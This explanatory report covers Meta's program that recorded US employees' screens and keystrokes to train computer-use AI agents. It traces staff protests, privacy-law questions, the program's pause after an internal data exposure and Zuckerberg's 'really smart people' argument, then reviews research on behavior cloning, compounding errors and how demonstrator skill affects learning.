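# Meta's Pause of Its Employee-Data AI Training Program and Zuckerberg's "Really Smart People" Argument

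## What the program recorded and how employees responded

The Model Capability Initiative (MCI) is a program by Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to train AI agents on recordings of how its employees in the United States used their work computers. The recording began in April 2026. Meta suspended it on 22 June after private conversations and performance data became accessible to all staff, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Before the suspension, more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against MCI, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, defended it by arguing that AI models learn by watching "really smart people do things".

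Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, answered employees' questions when the program launched, and Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote the memo that loosened its rules in June. The division builds Meta's AI models and ran MCI. Its head is Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data-labeling firm Scale AI. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025 for more than $14 billion (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Scale had built its business on collecting workflow data from contractors, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, so Wang was already familiar with turning records of people at work into training material.

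### What MCI collected

Meta wanted the recordings for computer-use agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks by operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. If someone asks an agent to file an expense report, for example, the model receives an image of the screen and chooses one action, such as clicking a certain point or typing a line of text. It then receives an image of the result and chooses the next action, repeating this until it has finished. The agent needs no special connection to the program it operates, which is useful because most office software is designed for people using a keyboard and mouse. However, one wrong click early on can make all the later actions wrong.

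Meta's models still had trouble with small steps of this sort, including choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A research scientist at the company wrote as much on 21 April, in the memo that introduced MCI to the Superintelligence Labs team, and added that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Reuters saw the memo, and Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026) reprints its report. The software captured mouse movements, the location of clicks, and keystrokes. It also took occasional snapshots of the screen for context. (A click at a given point means little to a model that has no record of what was there.)

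MCI ran only in approved applications and websites, including Gmail. Meta shared a list with staff that had more than 200 entries, according to a later Reuters report that appears in Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). Platformer reported that when employees asked how Meta would avoid capturing their health or financial information, Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns might do best not to check personal email on a work computer.

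One employee thought MCI had access to more data than Meta had disclosed. She analyzed its log files with the help of Claude, an AI model from the rival company Anthropic, and concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data-security software. She said this gave the program access to code changes, web page addresses, the times a computer slept and woke, and anything its user copied to the clipboard. She also found that MCI stored this material unencrypted. Other employees repeated the analysis, Allwork.Space reports, which gives her findings some weight. Her post later disappeared. A Meta spokesperson, Dave Arnold, called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not address the particular claims or say whether Meta had removed the post. The dispute concerns only the additional data, since nobody at Meta denied that MCI recorded keystrokes and took screen snapshots.

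### Why only in the United States

Meta installed MCI only on US employees' computers because, according to Platformer, European privacy law and worker protections rule out this kind of tracking. *After protests*, an article from the German technology site heise, says instead that such tracking would face significant legal hurdles in Germany and the rest of the EU. It adds that the United States has no comparable federal restriction, though some states require employers to inform their staff. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data, disclose what they collect, and meet strict conditions for especially sensitive data such as health information.

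The program also captured messages from employees abroad. If someone in Dublin wrote to a colleague in California, the message appeared on a recorded screen. Meta acknowledged this in a question-and-answer document for staff, and Arnold said the company had notified employees abroad "in the interest of transparency". In the same document, Meta told employees that it would separate the data from identifying information, so nobody could look up or delete one person's records, although Europeans have a right to have such records deleted.

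Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that even indirect capture of European employees' data could break the GDPR. She cited the rule of purpose limitation, arguing that people had written those messages to do their jobs and that training an AI model on them is a different and incompatible use. Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that European employees' data and the recording of screen content lay outside the tool's "primary purpose". That answer addresses Meta's intent but leaves open whether the capture was lawful, which is why Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called for the commission to investigate.

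### The terms at launch

When an employee asked whether there was any way to decline to participate, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Others asked what sort of privacy review the project had gone through, and he said it had completed "the usual kind".

Andy Stone, another Meta spokesperson, promised that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance, and that safeguards would protect "sensitive content". Allwork.Space notes that he did not specify which types of data the safeguards would keep out, so employees could not check whether the safeguards covered what was on their own screens. Common Dreams (2026) quotes leaked audio of a company meeting on 30 April, where Zuckerberg repeated the promise about how the data would be used and told staff that no human was watching what they did on their computers.

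Meta also presented MCI as an extension of existing monitoring. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that Meta's standard policies had long allowed it to inspect activity on company hardware. US employers have wide latitude to monitor work devices for security, training and evaluation. Using this activity to train AI seems to have been new. A mid-May WIRED article, reposted by a forum user, ataraxya, made this point, reporting that other companies building agents had typically gathered such recordings from volunteers, some of them paid.

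### The objections

All the employees' complaints involved a lack of consent. One engineer wrote on an internal forum for coders, in a post that nearly 20,000 coworkers saw, "I don't want to live in a world where humans" are "exploited for their training data". The engineer also said that screen capture felt like an invasion of privacy, but was more troubled by the norm Meta was setting for how companies treat people in the age of AI.

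In *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, reasonableklout shared a copy of the employees' petition on the forum Hacker News. Its organizers demanded that Zuckerberg and Meta's leadership stop collecting computer-use data for AI training from anyone who worked there, including interns and contract workers. The demand went further than an opt-in, which would have let Meta record people who agreed. It also went further than the organizers' own reasoning strictly required, since they mostly objected to data collection that was "intrusive, coercive, non-consensual". They also alleged that executives had received a selective opt-out, which they took as a sign that the leadership itself had limited confidence in the safeguards. They gave no evidence for this in the petition.

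The organizers' security argument was more concrete. They said a tool that records screens and keystrokes will eventually capture social security numbers and health records, and that whoever stores such data can lose control of it. They pointed to two earlier incidents at Meta. In 2024 the Irish regulator fined the company €91 million for storing user passwords in plain text, and in March 2026 an employee followed faulty instructions from an AI agent and exposed sensitive user data inside the company. The organizers also cited California's privacy statutes, which they said entitle employees to have their personal data corrected or deleted. If they were right, Meta's statement that it could not delete an individual's MCI records was a problem in California as well as in Europe.

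Employees also suspected that they were training their own replacements. Bosworth had added to that suspicion the day before MCI's launch, when he wrote to staff about a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. Later that week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. According to the log-file analysis, data on this scale could teach a model far more than how to click a dropdown menu, and would yield "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job".

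MCI cannot have caused the May layoffs, because Meta planned them before the first recording. Reuters had reported the plan more than a month before Meta confirmed it to staff. Employees feared what would come next, and they had more evidence for that concern. Reuters reported that Meta was considering further large cuts later in the year. About 2,000 people started work in May on a new Applied AI and Engineering team that was to build tools with MCI's data, and staff who volunteered for that team escaped the May layoffs, according to New York Times reporting that Common Dreams summarizes. Another 7,000 employees learned the week of the layoffs that Meta would reassign them to AI work. Employees could reasonably conclude in May that the safe jobs were those that used the recordings.

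Employees also had practical complaints. Those working from home found that MCI could use up a month's internet data allowance within days. It also drained laptop batteries.

### The petition and its numbers

The petition began to circulate inside Meta around 7 May. On 12 May employees left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers at several US offices, with the question "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" Both the flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects US workers who organize for better conditions, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Employees Protest Mouse-Tracking Software Amid Growing Unrest* (2026), another Reuters reprint. Two employees told WIRED that the company had removed some of the posters. Meta declined to comment on that claim.

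Press reports give different totals for the signatures, mostly because they come from different weeks:

| When | Signatures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 May, the day the layoffs began | more than 1,000 | Common Dreams, citing the New York Times |
| Early June | more than 1,500 | Entrepreneur |
| 22 June, as a figure for May | more than 1,600 | WIRED |
| 1 July | more than 1,600 | The Straits Times |

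The third row comes from WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. It is slightly inconsistent with the second row because the higher number falls in the earlier month, but all of these figures are minimums and the gap is small. The figure of nearly 20,000 in some accounts is the number of people who read the engineer's post, not the number of signatures.

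Meta had about 78,000 employees before the layoffs, so 1,600 signatures amount to roughly 2% of them. The share must have been higher among the US staff whom MCI recorded, but it was still a small minority. It is hard to judge opinion inside the company from the signatures, because signers gave their names and job titles in a month when Meta was choosing whom to dismiss. WIRED found that some employees who were reluctant to sign protested more quietly, by delaying the installation and putting up with a persistent notification. According to heise, others repeatedly ignored the consent prompt or found device settings that disabled the program. Sixteen current and former employees told WIRED that morale was the lowest on record and that MCI was among the main reasons.

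A group of Meta employees in Britain, where the company was not recording anyone, began a union drive with United Tech and Allied Workers. Eleanor Payne, who represents the union, told WIRED that workplace surveillance and the training of AI models were "the number one thing" behind it. She would not say how many people had joined.

### The June memo

Meta made some concessions on 2 June. *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) reported on a memo in which Kasriel announced new controls. He defended the original design, writing that his team "remain confident in the privacy protections we put in place at launch", but acknowledged complaints about personal data on work devices, battery life, and employees' lack of control over when the recording happened.

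The new control that drew the most attention let employees stop the recording for up to 30 minutes to "catch up on something personal", after which it resumed automatically. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* described it as a pause button in place of an off switch. The control helped someone who wanted to book a doctor's appointment, but it did much less for confidential work that took a whole day. Recording also remained the default, so anyone who forgot to pause it before opening a bank statement was no better off than in April.

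An exemption was the nearest thing to an off switch, and accounts of it differ. Entrepreneur told readers that workers could ask to leave the program entirely and called this "a way out". The Next Web observed that Kasriel had not set out the criteria for approval. The most specific version comes from the news site The Information, by way of heise, and names the groups who could apply:

- employees who handle sensitive content
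- employees who fear bandwidth problems when they work from home
- employees in the field with limited access to power

Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026), which also relies on The Information, likewise reports that only "some staff" could apply for an exemption. If that is right, employees who simply did not want Meta to record them had no grounds to apply. heise adds that the memo expanded existing exemptions, in which case Bosworth's April rule was never quite as absolute as he made it sound.

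Kasriel's team also changed how it handled the data. The software would summarize what an employee was doing instead of keeping the exact words they typed, and strict access controls would limit the raw data to a few engineers. In principle, this addressed the central security complaint, because a summary of an email reveals less than its text and a few people are easier to supervise than a whole company. But the protection depended entirely on Meta's engineers setting the permissions correctly, and before the end of the month the company was investigating why data from the program had been accessible to all employees.

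Some employees were not satisfied with any of this and went on demanding that Meta end the recording altogether.

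## What Zuckerberg and Meta said the data was for

Zuckerberg made his case for the recordings at a company-wide meeting a month before the June concessions. An employee asked him about "device monitoring", and he answered for about six minutes, according to *Zuck defends monitoring employees to win AI race in purported leaked audio* (Johnson, 2026). He told staff that AI models had reached a phase where they "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's own employees were smarter than the people it could hire to produce the same data. Meta had given a more modest purpose when it announced MCI nine days earlier.

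### The date of the remarks

The answer became public on 19 May, the day before the layoffs began, when More Perfect Union, a media organization that covers labor, posted leaked audio of it. More Perfect Union dated the meeting to 30 April, but some later reports put it in May. *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool* (Turner) refers to a "May staff meeting", and *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026), which covers the June memo, places it "last month".

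The April date is almost certainly right. Reuters listened to a town hall on Thursday 30 April, and Paul reported on it the same day, almost three weeks before the audio leaked. Her report covers the layoffs and does not quote the remark about smart people, so it confirms only the meeting. Neither Turner nor Tolomia names a day in May, and Tolomia also says Meta announced MCI "last month", though the announcement came in April. They probably mistook the month of the leak for the month of the meeting.

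When the clip first spread, NDTV could not establish whether it was real or a deepfake, and Meta did not reply to a request for comment from The Register, the technology site that published Johnson's article. There now seems to be little doubt that the clip is real, since WIRED quoted the audio in June as Zuckerberg's words without questioning its authenticity.

Zuckerberg made the remarks more than seven weeks before the pause, when he was arguing for the recording to continue. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) puts the phrase next to the news of the suspension, so a reader could easily mistake it for his comment on that decision. When Meta suspended MCI, spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the company was pausing the program while it investigated a security issue, according to *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

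### The case for recording employees

Zuckerberg started from a view about what AI models now need. Platformer notes that developers have already mined most of the easily accessible human writing, and that the fear of running out has pushed companies to create their own data. Records of people operating software are scarcer than text. Wang said in a 2024 interview, while he still ran Scale AI, that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data that's just sitting around anywhere". If he was right, someone has to produce that data, though he did not say how smart those people had to be.

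Zuckerberg said that "average intelligence" at Meta was "significantly higher" than among the people a company can get "if you're working through these contractors", meaning the firms that supply much of the industry's training data. Common Dreams cut the quotation off before the word "contractors", which makes it sound as if he ranked Meta's staff above people in general. In Johnson's fuller transcript, he also called the idea a "basic insight and hypothesis", so he was more tentative than the line that spread online. The comparison was slightly odd, since Meta part-owns Scale, which relies on such contractors.

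The press accounts don't report him offering any evidence about the intelligence of either group. Even if he was right about the averages, a company can test contractors and keep the best. Some contractors are also experienced professionals. Johnson cites a WIRED report that Handshake AI, a data vendor working for OpenAI, asked freelancers to upload real work from past and current jobs, including contracts, financial models and code repositories. The memo that introduced MCI invited "all Meta employees" to contribute, rather than only the most gifted, so the models would learn from what the whole US staff did during the workday.

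A better argument for using employees than their intelligence is that they were mostly handling Meta's own material. A freelancer who uploads a former employer's contracts may have no right to share them, and intellectual property lawyers warned that OpenAI's approach carried significant legal risk. Meta's employees were also doing real jobs, with the interruptions and half-finished tasks that exercises written for contractors tend to leave out.

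Zuckerberg expected a particularly large gain in coding. He said that having Meta's people build tools or solve tasks that help teach a model to code would "dramatically increase" its coding ability, and he thought this would happen faster than at companies without "thousands and thousands of extremely strong engineers". The claim that skill matters is most plausible for coding, because strong and weak programmers produce visibly different work.

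In Zuckerberg's coding example, engineers solve problems in order to teach a model, whereas MCI collected clicks and keystrokes while people worked on other things. Meta had a separate effort for coding. It created its Applied AI engineering team in March to improve its models' coding, and began transferring "strong" software engineers there in April, according to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Zuckerberg also treated coding separately from what MCI did, which he described only after the coding example. He said "another thing" Meta's system had to be good at was using computers, and that it would learn this by watching "really smart people use computers".

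Using strong engineers as teachers also has a drawback that Zuckerberg did not mention in the published remarks. *The Pulse*, an article in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reported that some teams at Meta lost key engineers to AI labeling, along with their critical knowledge of the systems. When Meta uses an engineer instead of paying a contractor, it loses whatever the engineer would otherwise have built or kept running, so the engineer's data has to be much better to justify the choice.

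Zuckerberg's forecast of an advantage over competitors was conditional. He expected "a very big advantage if we can do it". If a model does learn more from better demonstrators, Meta would have an advantage over a small laboratory, or one that relies on contractors, but not over every rival. Johnson cites a report by The Information that Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were also using their own employees to generate and refine training data. Microsoft reportedly saw its thousands of software engineers as a competitive advantage for GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant.

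### His assurances about privacy

Zuckerberg promised staff that no human was watching them. In the same answer, he said that Meta stripped out content "as much as is possible" and used none of the data for surveillance or performance tracking. He said the data's sole purpose was to feed "a very large amount of content into the AI model".

These assurances vary in strength. The one about performance tracking is fairly clear and agrees with what Stone, the Meta spokesperson, had told Reuters in April. But it described only current practice, while Stone had said that Meta would not use the data that way in future.

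The assurance about content is much weaker. As Johnson points out, Zuckerberg did not say that the data would be anonymous. "As much as is possible" also sets no standard that an employee could check. And he used the word "content" both for what Meta removed and for what it fed to the model. Presumably he meant personal details in the first case and work in the second, but a screen often shows both at once, and the software would have to tell them apart. It did not do so reliably. According to documents that WIRED saw, the data that Meta left open to its own staff in June included private conversations.

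Zuckerberg's statement that nobody was looking did not address who could look, which depended on Meta's access controls. It also implied that monitoring matters only if a person reads the results. Two law professors who spoke to Reuters in April saw monitoring differently. Ifeoma Ajunwa of Yale said that keystroke logging subjects office workers to a level of real-time surveillance previously experienced only by delivery drivers and gig workers. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto said that power shifts toward employers when workers know they are being monitored. If De Stefano is right, this shift happens even if nobody opens the recordings.

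### What Meta had said in April

The data described in the 21 April memo, such as how people use dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, required much less than the skill of exceptional people. Stone similarly told the press that Meta's models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers so that the company could build agents to help people with "everyday tasks".

An intern or a contractor can choose from a dropdown menu about as well as a senior engineer. For this purpose, the advantage of using employees was convenience, because they already worked on laptops that Meta controlled. Nine days later, Zuckerberg talked about how smart people "accomplish tasks", which is a far more ambitious thing for a model to learn.

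The two aims can be part of the same plan, since an agent that gets stuck on a menu can't do an expert's work in ordinary office software. But they would justify different programs. Meta could have taught agents to use menus by recording almost anyone, including paid volunteers. It needed strong programmers to teach expert coding, but it could have asked them to take part. Neither aim explains why Meta had to record its US staff in general, in applications as personal as Gmail, and at first without an opt-out.

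Bosworth's memo comes closer to an explanation. On 20 April, the day before the MCI announcement, he told employees that Meta would increase its internal data collection as part of an effort called the Agent Transformation Accelerator, formerly "AI for Work". He planned for agents to "primarily do the work", and part of employees' job would be to "help them improve". When an agent made a mistake, an employee would step in, and the agent could "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better the next time. Meta was already urging staff to use agents for coding and other work, even where this slowed them down in the short term. That use would have produced many corrections for the agents to learn from.

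Bosworth also promised to be "rigorous" about building up data and "evals" (tests of how well a model performs) for "all the types of interactions we have as we go about our work". This aim does call for recordings from across the company, because if agents are to do most of Meta's work, they need examples from most of its jobs, however smart the people in those jobs are.

He did not explain how Meta would train the agents, but Stone acknowledged to Reuters that MCI's data would be among the inputs. Employees therefore had Meta's confirmation that the recordings were connected with agents that would do their work.

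### The charge that staff were training their replacements

Employees immediately complained that they were training their replacements. *Meta employees freak out at training their replacements* (Heath, 2026) reports that a follow-up memo went out on the day of the announcement, conceding that "there has been a lot of concern about this". According to Common Dreams, one employee told Bosworth that his "callousness" toward his own staff's concerns was concerning.

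Zuckerberg's argument strengthened their complaint. If the recordings were valuable because the people in them were exceptionally able, then Meta wanted its models to acquire the ability that made those people worth employing. Such a model would threaten their jobs in a way that one trained only to use a dropdown menu would not. Platformer compared MCI to Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice in which managers timed factory workers with stopwatches and broke skilled labor into small motions that cheaper workers could perform. At Meta, AI agents would take the place of those cheaper workers.

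Not everyone who objected thought this outcome was certain. Mack Ward, a software engineer who urged colleagues to sign the petition, wrote that "AI is a freight train, but the future is not a foregone conclusion." He wanted time to consider how society should go about it. Chen Avnery, an independent adviser on AI governance, was more fatalistic. He told Common Dreams that every company was training AI on its employees and that Meta had "just said it out loud". The reports about Microsoft and xAI partly support this, but they don't show that every company does it.

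Meta came closest to replying at the 30 April meeting, where Zuckerberg said the company had two major costs, computing infrastructure and people, and that spending more on one left less for the other. He told staff that getting everyone to use AI tools and work more efficiently "is not the thing that's driving layoffs", Paul reported. He also said the cuts were unrelated to Meta's efforts to build autonomous agents.

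That answers a question about the May layoffs. Employees were also worried about what would happen once the agents worked. Zuckerberg said "we'll see how all this stuff trends", declined to rule out further cuts, and told them he had no "crystal ball" plan for the next three years. He may have been candid, but he offered little reassurance to employees whose work Meta was recording. Platformer notes that on an earlier earnings call he had told investors that projects which once needed big teams could "now be accomplished by a single very talented person". In his memo, Bosworth did leave people a role supervising the agents, but he did not say how many supervisors Meta would need.

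Later reporting gave the employees' suspicion more support. The Pragmatic Engineer discusses a Reuters investigation into "Project OT", Meta's plan to make teams 60% smaller because of AI. Cuts on that scale did not happen, although some teams shrank by 30–40% and struggled with the remaining work. The newsletter concludes that the employees had been right, and that Meta's AI initiatives aimed to lay off as many of them as possible without changing overall productivity. "As many as possible" is a stronger claim than a 60% target supports. The plan also does not show that MCI's recordings replaced anyone, which is unlikely after only two months of collection. But the plan is hard to reconcile with what Zuckerberg told staff on 30 April, when he presented the layoffs and the agents as separate matters.

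## Whether models learn better from recordings of skilled people

Zuckerberg called his argument a hypothesis, and researchers have tested parts of it. Some have trained robots on demonstrations from operators of differing skill, and others have trained computer-use agents on recordings of hired annotators. Robots learned better from more skilled operators, though on one task the advantage nearly vanished when the robot had more time. Computer-use researchers put more weight on the range of tasks, the goal attached to each recording, and written reasoning that explains each action. MCI recorded ordinary work without asking employees to state their goals.

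### How recorded work becomes training data

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes in detail how to turn recordings of people using computers into training data. Its dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks that people carried out while a program recorded video of the screen and the mouse and keyboard signals. Meta's engineers would have had to take much the same steps with MCI's recordings.

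The raw recordings are too dense to train on. A single task can produce thousands of events, because the computer registers every small movement of the mouse. Wang and colleagues wrote rules that keep only the start and end of a mouse movement, join key presses into text, and merge consecutive scrolls into one. This leaves a short list of actions, such as clicking a point or typing a phrase.

Their software then pairs each action with an image of the screen just before it. For clicks, the software goes back to before the mouse started moving and takes the last frame that looked different. At the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the right button, so a model trained on that image could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

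Next, someone has to cut the recording into tasks and attach a goal to each. AgentNet's annotators made this easy by recording one task at a time and writing an instruction for it, which a language model later made more precise. MCI ran throughout the workday, while employees switched between email, documents and chat. A person or a program would have to work out where each task began and ended, then guess its goal from the actions. A wrong guess would teach the model to connect sensible actions with the wrong request.

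Private content also has to be removed from the recordings. AgentNet's annotators signed consent forms and could review and edit a recording before they submitted it. At Meta, the company did this instead, and it knew less than the employee about what on the screen was private. Removing content also reduces what a model can learn. Without the typed text, a model can still learn where to click but not what to write. Kasriel's June change, which replaced employees' exact words with a summary of their activity, probably had this effect.

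### The behavior cloning objective

The simplest way to train on the finished pairs is behavior cloning, in which the model learns to predict the action that the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe it as a way of turning imitation into an ordinary prediction problem. For computer use, training minimizes this quantity:

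L = Σ −log π(a | o, g)

- Σ means that the terms are added up over all the recorded steps.
- π is the model, also called the policy, which gives a probability to every action it could take.
- a is the action the person actually took at that step.
- o is the observation, usually a screenshot and often a few earlier ones.
- g is the goal, written as an instruction.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The penalty for a step is zero if the model gave the recorded action a probability of 1, and it rises without limit as that probability approaches 0.

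Suppose an employee wants to request leave from 14 July and has to choose the date from a dropdown menu. The recording gives four steps, and a partly trained model might give the recorded actions these probabilities:

| Screen (o) | Recorded action (a) | π(a given o, g) | −log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave form, date menu closed | click the menu's arrow | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Menu open at 1–10 July | scroll down | 0.60 | 0.511 |
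| Menu showing 11–20 July | click "14 July" | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Menu closed, field shows 14 July | end the task | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The total is 1.36, and half of it comes from the third step, where the model might be giving a lot of probability to 15 July, one line further down. If training raises the probability of the correct click to 0.90, the total falls to 0.77. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so a total of 1.36 means the model had about a 26% chance of choosing all four recorded actions if it saw the same four screens.

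The goal g matters in this example because another employee may have had the same menu open and clicked 18 July. Without g, the training data contains two identical screens with different correct answers, and the model can at best learn how often Meta's employees take leave on each date.

The formula also has no term for whether an action was good. If the employee had clicked 15 July by mistake and then reopened the menu, the model would learn to predict both the mistake and the correction. A skilled demonstrator therefore improves the data by making fewer mistakes and better choices. But whoever prepares the data can get part of this benefit by finding and removing the bad steps.

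### Why small errors grow

An agent that chooses the right action 99% of the time can still fail many long tasks. If each step succeeds independently and the task needs every step, the agent completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). At 95% accuracy per step, it completes only about 8% of them. AgentNet's tasks are shorter, averaging 18.6 steps. For a task of that length, the same calculation gives a completion rate of about 83% at 99% accuracy and 39% at 95%.

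Errors are not independent, though, because a cloned model has learned only from screens that the demonstrators reached. If it picks the wrong date, it may get a warning that none of them triggered, and its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates their result for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in a given situation. If the model has a probability ε of guessing the wrong action at each step, and each of H steps is worth up to one point, then it scores at most about min{H, εH²} points below the demonstrator. H is squared because the model has H chances to make a mistake, and a mistake can spoil up to H steps if the model never recovers. With an error rate of 1%, the bound is about 1 point out of 10 on a 10-step task but 25 out of 50 on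 a 50-step task.

This is a worst case. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell also showed that behavior cloning cannot improve on the squared term in general. But errors do less damage in many real tasks, and Foster and colleagues found conditions under which the loss grows much more slowly. If the model uses the same parameters at every step and the demonstrator is consistent, the loss grows only in proportion to H. If the whole task is worth a fixed amount however long it takes, as when an agent either succeeds or fails, the bound doesn't grow with length. This works because the logarithmic objective measures how well the model fits an entire recorded sequence. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with the theory, as the gap between model and demonstrator stayed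 flat or shrank slightly when the tasks got longer.

The result assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly. It also weakens if the demonstrator is inconsistent, and the squared growth can then return. Thousands of Meta employees together are an inconsistent demonstrator, since some would pick 14 July with the mouse and others would type it.

OpenCUA's results suggest that multiplying per-step success rates is too pessimistic for computer use. The project's 32-billion-parameter model chose an accepted action on 79.1% of steps in a test built from held-out recordings. If errors were independent and any error caused failure, the model would finish about 3% of 15-step tasks. In live software, with a limit of 15 steps, it completed 29.7% of tasks. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different tasks, but many errors must be harmless or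 repairable. For example, a stray click on an empty part of the screen usually does nothing. The recordings-based test may also mark some actions wrong that would have worked.

Still, small differences can decide whether an agent succeeds. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller model 16 times on each task with randomness in its choices turned off, so that only details such as the system date changed between runs. The model succeeded in about 20% of runs, but it completed about 39% of the tasks at least once.

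One remedy is to let the model act and have an expert provide the correct action in the situations it reaches. Ross and others introduced one such method, DAgger, in 2011. Bosworth's plan for agents to learn from the moments when employees stepped in is similar. It would give Meta examples of how to recover from an agent's mistakes, whereas MCI's recordings of people doing their own work show only how they recover from human mistakes. Foster and colleagues found that correcting the model in this way has no guaranteed advantage without further assumptions, though they expect it often helps in practice.

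### Experiments with demonstrators of different skill

A well-known test of how demonstrators' skill affects learning comes from robotics. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people control a simulated robot arm remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. In one task, Can, the arm moves a drink can from one bin to another. In another, Square, it fits a square nut onto a rod, which takes more precision. The researchers trained models on 100 demonstrations from each pair of operators, using behavior cloning with and without memory of earlier steps.

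| Task and method | Experienced | Adequate | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, plain cloning | 83.3% | 72.0% | 56.7% |
| Can, with memory | 99.3% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| Square, plain cloning | 58.7% | 27.3% | 22.0% |
| Square, with memory | 66.0% | 45.3% | 39.3% |

These success rates support Zuckerberg's premise that better demonstrators produce better models, but the size of the advantage depends on the task and the learning method. On the easier task, adding memory nearly closed the gap. The researchers reported the best result from each training run, which somewhat inflates the percentages, but they did this for all three groups.

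Five years later, *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reused these recordings to measure how many demonstrations from inexperienced operators it takes to replace those from experienced ones. On Square, with the usual 25-second time limit, it took 1.55 times as many, or about 62 to replace 40. Most of this difference came from speed, because the inexperienced operators were slow and so were the models trained on their demonstrations. With a 100-second limit, the ratio fell to 1.11. On Can, it fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so the slower operators' demonstrations on that task were worse in some way that extra time did not fix.

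If ratios like these held for office work, Meta could make up for less skilled demonstrators by collecting somewhat more data, and the choice would then depend on cost. Inexperienced operators also took longer to record each Square demonstration, and Guo and colleagues calculate that using them instead of experienced operators would save money only if they earned less than about a third as much per hour. Meta would need to make a similar comparison between contractors and the engineers it had moved to labeling full time. MCI is different because Meta was already paying the employees to do their jobs, so an extra hour of recording cost it little.

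The robot ratios may not apply directly to MCI. The ratios come from two tasks and four people, and "skill" there means practice at steering a robot arm, whereas Zuckerberg was talking about intelligence. A brilliant engineer may be slower at filing an expense report than an office manager who does it every week, and an agent should copy the office manager's recording. Robot movements are also continuous, while an agent mostly chooses among separate actions such as key presses. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding errors can grow exponentially in continuous control but at most with the square of the task's length when actions are separate. A clumsy demonstration may therefore do less harm to an agent that uses office software.

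### Mixing people and keeping mistakes

Meta recorded most of its US staff, so a model trained on the recordings would learn from many people at once. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, mixing demonstrations from different operators made them less useful than they were separately. On the Square task, a training set split equally between experienced and inexperienced operators needed 13% more demonstrations than predicted from the value of each group's demonstrations alone. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, models trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for models trained only on the inexperienced operators' demonstrations. Even combining the two experienced operators gave worse results than using one of them alone, at least with small training sets. Mixing also appeared to hurt a second type of model, a diffusion policy, but that evidence was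 weaker and consistent with no effect.

The earlier robot study had a more encouraging result for mixing skill levels. Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 demonstrations from inexperienced operators to 100 from experienced ones on Square. Plain cloning fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, but the version with memory improved from 66.0% to 73.3%. The version with memory may have been better at recognizing which way of doing the task it was following, so the extra data helped more than the inconsistency hurt.

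Less skilled demonstrators can also provide useful examples that experts rarely do. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that non-experts' demonstrations include recovery strategies and cover a wider range of situations, both of which help a model trained on mixed data. For example, a recording of someone opening the wrong menu and closing it shows the model how to correct that mistake. The paper also warns that demonstrations can stray too far from a normal path and lead a model that imitates them into situations it can't recover from.

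Wang and colleagues applied this idea to computer use in OpenCUA. Earlier projects had asked annotators for flawless recordings, but OpenCUA allowed mistakes. A language model compared the screens before and after each action and flagged steps that were wrong or unnecessary. The model being trained was not taught to copy the flagged steps, but the reasoning attached to later steps could mention the mistake and explain the correction. In the leave example, the model would learn what to do after someone clicked 15 July without learning to click it.

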